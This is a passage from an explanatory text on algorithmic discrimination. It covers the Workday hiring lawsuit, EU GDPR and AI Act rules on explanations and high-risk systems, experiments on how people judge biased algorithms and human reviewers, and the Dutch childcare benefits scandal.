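| Can a vendor be liable? | Yes, as the employers' agent | It is only a software vendor | Yes, if the allegations are true |

Workday denies all wrongdoing. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants and "are not trained to use—or even identify" traits such as race, age or disability. This is a better answer to an allegation of direct discrimination than to one of disparate impact, because a model can have a disparate impact without using or identifying a protected trait. The shop chain's model with 40 features, for example, doesn't use or identify sex. In June 2026 Workday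 also said it rigorously tests its products to make sure they don't harm protected groups (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

### What the lawsuit has not uncovered

The plaintiffs asked for the results of those tests. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold the data because its lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the company did not lose this protection by telling the public that it tests for bias. They advise other companies to have lawyers direct their testing too. Without this protection, companies might test less because any bad result could become evidence against them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what a company says about its results.

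The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because Workday has no legal right to demand that data from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. She did order Workday to produce the reports it had given the government on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire its staff. Those reports may help show what Workday knew about disparities, but they cannot show how the tools affected applicants at thousands of other employers.

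In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

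Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications fail at any employer, so similar results among people who were mostly rejected are weak evidence of whether the software changed their chances. A comparison could be informative if it covered all applicants and adjusted for differences between the jobs. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. More than three years of litigation have settled important questions about who can be sued, but have not produced a public estimate of how the software affects any protected group.

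### Explanations and high-risk systems in the EU

In the European Union, people can ask for an explanation without suing for discrimination. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have significant effects, and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company that supplies scores therefore can't always avoid these rules by leaving the final decision to its customer.

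In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court explained what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her data the system had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides what she may see.

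This addresses secrecy and the customer's lack of expertise, but it covers only a decision about one person. If the woman rejected by the shop chain lived in the EU, she could learn that her career gap lowered her score, but not whether the chain rejected women more often than men.

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem more directly by regulating the system itself. It treats many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training data for possible bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The Act also gives people a right to have the organisation that used a high-risk system explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements.

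An amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, someone who suspects that a hiring model discriminates will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and on discrimination law, which requires her to find evidence of a disparity first.

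## How a model's output makes a discriminatory decision look legitimate

The woman the shop chain rejected will look for evidence of discrimination only if she suspects it. If a recruiter had turned her down, she might have wondered whether he disliked hiring women. That suspicion can seem unreasonable when a model is involved, because her score of 0.34 looks like a measurement, the chain used the same formula for everyone, and nobody there seems to have wanted to keep women out. If she complains anyway, the software vendor can blame the chain, the chain can blame the software, and the manager who confirmed the rejection can say he followed the score.

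None of this shows that the decision was fair. A decision has false legitimacy if people accept it because it came from a model and its merits don't justify that acceptance. Psychologists have tested several of these effects separately, usually by describing the same discrimination to two groups and changing only who or what was responsible.

### A score that looks like a fact

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight such experiments. Most concerned a fictional technology company that received many applications from women for engineering jobs but hired almost none. In the basic version, an audit traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where each application received one to five stars and women systematically got fewer. Half the participants read that a human resources (HR) specialist had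 awarded the stars, and the other half read that a self-learning algorithm had. Participants then gave their views on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Judgement | HR specialist | Algorithm | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker is objective | 25 | 51 | 1.04 |
| Prejudice was the motive | 72 | 54 | 0.69 |
| The decision-maker discriminated | 89 | 80 | 0.41 |
| I am outraged by the discrimination | 73 | 61 | 0.42 |
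| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 67 | 49 | 0.61 |

The first three rows come from one experiment with 230 people, the fourth from another with 770, and the last from a third experiment with 225 men.

The biggest difference was in perceived objectivity. The use of numbers can't explain this by itself, because the HR specialist also gave star ratings. Participants seem to have assumed that an algorithm reaches its numbers in a better way. The researchers measured objectivity by asking whether the decision-maker was data-driven, relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions. A model trained on recruiters' decisions is data-driven but still affected by personal opinions, because its data consist of them.

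The effect is partial. On average, participants were undecided about the algorithm's objectivity (51) and still largely agreed that it had discriminated (80 out of 100).

### One rule for everyone

People may also excuse an algorithm because it applies the same rule to everybody. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, found that people were less likely to see bias in disparities by sex or race when an algorithm made the decisions than when a person did. Participants believed that algorithms follow the same procedures for everyone and ignore what is particular about each individual. That sounds like a guarantee of equal treatment, but the rule itself can discriminate, as the admissions formula at St George's did.

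Members of stigmatised groups judged algorithms this leniently too. Bonezzi and Ostinelli also found that this leniency made people more willing to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes. The link to stereotypes makes sense, because people who think a procedure treated everyone alike will tend to attribute a gap in outcomes to the people it judged. But in one experiment by Bigman and colleagues, participants who read about a discriminatory algorithm were no more likely to agree that men are statistically better than women at maths than those who read about a discriminatory HR specialist. The averages were 19.8 and 19.7 out of 100. This result comes from one question about one stereotype, so it limits Bonezzi and Ostinelli's finding more than it refutes it.

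People may also assume that an algorithm is fair before it makes any particular decision. In *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination*, Jago and Laurin (2022) ran seven studies to test whether people expect algorithms to discriminate less than humans do. Bigman and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people see algorithms as more impartial.

### Nobody who meant it

People are less outraged by the algorithm mainly because they see less prejudice behind its decisions. When Bigman and colleagues controlled for how much prejudice participants saw, the difference in outrage between the algorithm and the HR specialist disappeared. Whether participants thought the discrimination was intentional also mattered, but less. The researchers call the difference an algorithmic outrage deficit. It also appeared for discrimination by race and age, and ranged from 0.26 standard deviations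 in a broadly representative British sample to 0.80 in a small experiment on race.

The evidence from two of the eight main experiments is weaker. The difference in outrage was not statistically significant at first, so the researchers recruited enough additional people to detect a smaller effect. Adding participants after a nonsignificant result makes a false positive more likely, but the researchers registered the additions in advance, and both results survived a correction for testing twice. Five further experiments also found the deficit.

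A better test of the explanation changes the apparent motive behind the algorithm but not the algorithm itself. In one experiment, some participants read that the same discriminatory software came from a company known for mistreating women, and others that it came from a company founded and run by women. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.83 for the first company's software and 4.96 for the second's, compared with 5.85 for a human who discriminated. The same discrimination can therefore cause less outrage when the vendor has a good reputation.

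Another experiment complicates this account. Bigman and colleagues described the algorithm either as a calculating tool or as something like a person, with tastes and opinions. Participants rated the humanlike algorithm as more prejudiced (60 out of 100, compared with 46), but their outrage was 52 in both cases. The researchers suggest that people also trust and forgive humanlike machines more.

The deficit does not seem to come from ignorance of the technology. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, it was larger for those who said they knew more about AI and absent for those who said they knew relatively little.

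Bigman and colleagues do not call the milder reaction a mistake. A model feels no hostility towards women, so it is reasonable to see less prejudice in it. The participants who judged the company's liability were told that the claim required proof of intentional prejudice, and they may have applied that rule correctly. The error is to conclude that a decision was not discriminatory because the model had no motive. A woman loses the same job whether a person or a model discriminates against her, and the recruiters whose decisions the model learned to copy may have been prejudiced.

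### Responsibility in pieces

Responsibility is harder to assign when a screening model discriminates than when one recruiter working for one employer does, because the model involves a vendor that built it, an employer that chose the target and threshold, and perhaps a manager who confirmed each result. Workday, one such vendor, says that its customers make the decisions.

The experiments described here provide less evidence about how people divide blame than about motive, because none asked participants to share blame among a vendor, an employer and a reviewer. In the closest one, Bigman and colleagues asked participants to compare two companies that hired unusually few women, one because of an algorithm and the other because of an HR specialist. Negative judgements averaged 54 out of 100 for the company with the algorithm and 60 for the other. When the companies instead hired unusually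 many women, the one with the algorithm got less credit, 42 against 51. People seem to give a company somewhat less blame or credit for its results when an algorithm produced them.

### When people distrust the algorithm instead

Plenty of research, however, has found algorithm aversion, which is people's tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm performs better, especially after they have seen the algorithm make a mistake. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) tested whether this aversion extends to judgements of fairness. They showed 179 people ten loan applicants, five men and five women, with a prediction of whether each would repay. Some participants believed the predictions came from a credit analyst, and others believed they came from a statistical model. After each prediction, participants learned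 whether the applicant had repaid.

Eight of the ten applicants repaid, four men and four women. The unbiased predictions were wrong about two of the men and two of the women, while the biased ones were wrong about all four women and none of the men. Participants rated the model as less fair, less accurate and harder to understand than the analyst, although both made the same predictions. This difference appeared as soon as participants saw one mistake, and it grew when the mistakes were biased. They judged a biased analyst about as favourably as an unbiased model.

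Both reactions can occur in the same person. Bigman and colleagues measured anger at a company before and after participants learned that it discriminated.

| Outrage at the company, 0–100 | HR specialist | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Before participants learned of the discrimination | 11 | 24 |
| Afterwards | 60 | 65 |
| Increase | 49 | 41 |

People disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, but news of the discrimination angered them less. The two reactions roughly cancelled out, leaving a difference of about 4 points that was not statistically significant. So someone who objects to automated hiring may still underreact to evidence that a particular system discriminates.

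How harshly people judge a model also depends on what they know about its decisions. Participants in the loan experiment saw creditworthy women refused one after another, each time with proof of the error. Those who read about the technology company got only a summary. Real lenders' customers are closer to the second group, because selective labels remove the kind of proof that made people judge the model most harshly.

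People also condemn an algorithm when they are told plainly that it favours the privileged. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 Americans, who read about software that helped companies choose whom to interview or courts decide whom to release on bail. Participants were told that, among people with similar records, the software preferred historically privileged groups, preferred historically marginalised groups, or treated everyone equally. A control group was told nothing about whom it preferred. The type of algorithm accounted for about 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail, leaving out variation explained by other parts of the experiment.

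In the hiring experiment, participants gave the software that favoured the privileged the worst ratings for fairness, objectivity, trust and support. In the bail experiment, they rated software that favoured marginalised groups just as badly. Participants disagreed most about software that favoured marginalised groups. Liberals supported it more than conservatives did in the hiring experiment, and people who were not white rated it higher than white people did in the bail experiment.

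Because every version involved an algorithm, the study can't show whether people would have judged a human more harshly. It does suggest how a biased model might escape criticism. Participants condemned discrimination when the researchers spelled it out. All of them, including the control group, read that the software had learned from past human decisions. Some versions added that those decisions had long favoured privileged groups, but this made no significant difference to how participants rated the software.

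Members of the disadvantaged group also respond to the stated cause of the discrimination. In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) told 366 African Americans about a hospital chain whose facial recognition software had made mistakes when admitting new doctors to its buildings. The errors disadvantaged Black doctors in some versions and favoured them in others. When participants learned that the software disadvantaged Black doctors because its training data were unrepresentative, their willingness to recommend the hospital averaged 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. When they read about the same discrimination without that explanation, it averaged 4.0, no lower than when the software favoured Black doctors.

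Sarial-Abi and Giannetti report a similar backlash when an algorithm used proxies for race, but not when it used a statistical generalisation about a group, such as women taking more leave to care for relatives. They argue that people see the use of unrepresentative data and proxies as the way a prejudiced person sorts others, but regard statistics as neutral facts. If so, the hospital software that predicted cost might have seemed acceptable, because Black patients did cost less than equally ill white patients.

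People's judgment of an algorithm can also depend on what they compare it with. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, participants were more likely to think that race had influenced an algorithm than that it had influenced them. They were also more likely to correct decisions they believed an algorithm had made. This does not contradict the outrage deficit, because people are more suspicious of a stranger's motives than of their own. The finding also suggests that an employer could help recruiters notice their own bias by showing them a model trained on their decisions.

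In a survey, 11,000 people in eight European countries rated how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters in public-sector hiring. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that AI tended to look better to the half who were asked about humans first, while those asked about AI first became more critical of human recruiters. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warns that advocates of AI could win acceptance by dwelling on human failings without showing that a particular system is fair. It is still right to compare AI with people, but the comparison needs evidence about the system in question.

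### Whether a reviewer restores scrutiny

Organisations often answer these worries by keeping a person in charge. That helps only if the person would notice a biased recommendation and reject it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people and 16 occupations, half high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In the remaining trials, participants therefore had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

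Each person did this once without advice and three times with recommendations from simulated software. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance of choosing more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
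| Always for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without the software's advice, participants showed almost no racial preference. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the software's preference almost exactly. They corrected that preference only when it was total, and then only slightly. The software created a large disparity whichever race it favored, so participants were not just using it as cover for a preference they already had.

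The four good candidates were so alike that participants had little reason to overrule the software, whereas a recruiter who can see that a rejected applicant is better might object. The participants also came from an online panel, and most had little or no experience of hiring. But time pressure and similar applicants are common in real screening, and Cowgill's professional screeners also agreed with a model much more often once they knew its choice.

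Doubting the software did little to protect participants from its bias. When it always recommended against white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called its advice poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they were without advice. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, choices changed by only 4% on average when the software followed the familiar stereotype, with white men in high-status jobs and others in low-status ones, but by 49.3% when it did the opposite. They may have recognised only the first pattern as bias.

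Participants who first took an implicit association test seemed to make less stereotypical choices, by about 13 percentage points. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers sometimes use it in bias training. Those who took it first chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs and Asian candidates less often for low-status jobs. The result is promising but tentative, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The effect also varied with the status of the job but not clearly with the recommendation, so the test may have changed participants' choices in general without making them more resistant to biased software.

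Reviewers may also stop making an effort. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the software that advised them. Recruiters with better software spent less time and effort on the résumés and more often accepted its choice automatically. Their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with worse software, who stayed alert and learned when to disagree with it. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

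Reviewers' declining effort is especially dangerous for a small group, though Dell'Acqua did not test for discrimination. Suppose a model is right about 95% of men and 70% of women, and 180 men and 20 women apply. It makes 9 mistakes about the men and 6 about the women, so it is right 92.5% of the time overall. A reviewer who learns from experience to trust the model will check its decisions less carefully, even though it is wrong about 30% of the women.

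In an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), cited by Wilson and colleagues, people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. But bias is hard to notice for someone who handles one application at a time, because a disparity is visible only across many. It is even harder to notice if reviewers absorb the bias themselves, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023) also show, in a formal model and a laboratory experiment, that an algorithm's design choices can have the opposite of their usual effects when a biased person makes the final decision. For example, if a developer removes sex from a model, recruiters might adjust its scores according to their own beliefs about women.

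Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, by contrast, narrowed the racial gap that their risk score alone would have produced. Reviewers can restore scrutiny if they have relevant information that the model lacks, and the time and authority to act on it. Officials in the Netherlands had the authority, but they could not see why the model had flagged a family.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

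The Dutch tax administration pays working parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. It pays in advance, using parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settles the exact amount later, so mistakes are common. In 2013, politicians demanded tougher action against fraud after news that a gang had organised false benefit claims by Bulgarians. That year, the administration began using a risk classification model to decide which applications its staff should check.

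*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the model learned from past cases which characteristics went with errors. The model gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1 and sent the highest-scoring applications to officials for a manual check. One of the characteristics was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it received higher scores.

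In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the administration's use of nationality to measure risk was unlawful and discriminatory. The administration needed to know whether a parent was living in the country legally, but it could have established that without using nationality this way. The regulator also found that officials had used nationality when looking for organised fraud. It found that in 2018 the administration still held data on the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier. The regulator fined the administration €2.75 million in 2021.

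An official who received a high-scoring file was not told what had raised the score. If it was the applicant's nationality, the official could not discount it, and a parent who asked why she had been chosen could not get an answer. Amnesty argues that this made the manual check a poor safeguard. The official could examine the paperwork but could not judge whether the family should have been under suspicion.

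During a check, the administration often stopped payments and asked for documents without explaining what was missing. Parents who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs themselves, or could not prove that they had paid, might have to return the whole year's allowance. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs, and marriages broke down. The government has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. Single parents and people with low incomes were hit hard because they received the largest allowances, and many victims had a migrant background.

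In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee found that the administration had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee also blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, again found failures in all three branches of the state.

### What the model caused and what it did not

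Officials used the model to choose some of the families they checked, but it did not set the penalty, so accounts that blame an algorithm for the whole scandal exaggerate its role.

| Decision | Who or what made it | Would removing the model have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which individual applications to check | The model, from 2013 | Yes, though staff might also have been biased |
| Which childcare agencies to investigate, along with their customers | Officials in anti-fraud teams | No |
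| How much a family had to repay | The law, as officials and courts read it | No |
| Who could repay in affordable instalments | Officials, who refused parents they accused of intent or gross negligence | No |

In the best-known case, a Dutch anti-fraud team stopped the allowances of about 300 families in 2014 because they used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman condemned the families' treatment in 2017, and a government advisory committee later described the tax administration's approach as institutionally biased. Officials had chosen the agency and treated its customers as suspects as a group, without needing a model to do either.

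The effects of the selection and the penalty multiplied each other. Suppose 1,000 Dutch families and 1,000 families of other nationalities each receive €10,000 a year, and 5% of each group have made an error worth €300. The model sends 10% of the Dutch families and 20% of the others for checks, without being any better at finding errors in either group.

| | Dutch families | Other families | Gap |
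|---|---|---|---|
| Families checked | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Errors found | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Total repaid if families return only the error | €1,500 | €3,000 | €1,500 |
| Total repaid if families return everything | €50,000 | €100,000 | €50,000 |

The model doubles the burden on the other families under either rule. The harsh rule multiplies everyone's burden by 33 and widens the gap from €1,500 to €50,000. A fair model would have spread the harm evenly without reducing it much. Replacing the harsh rule with a proportionate one would have made the discrimination far less destructive, though it would not have removed it.

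The administration removed nationality from the model in October 2018, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, let the administration demand full repayment from families for small errors until October 2019. During that year, other features in the model could still stand in for nationality. Dutch journalists later reported that a low income had also raised an applicant's score.

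Responsibility was divided. Officials could point to a score or to the law, judges to parliament's wording, and ministers to the officials who carried out the policy. The public did become angry, but only after lawyers, journalists and two members of parliament had spent years pressing for documents and publicising individual families' stories. People were far angrier about how the families had been treated than about the model.

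It is harder to say how much the model itself enlarged the disparity. The natural comparison is with the families that officials would have picked for checks without it, but there seems to be no published estimate of that. The same officials used nationality in their own investigations, so their choices might have been no fairer.
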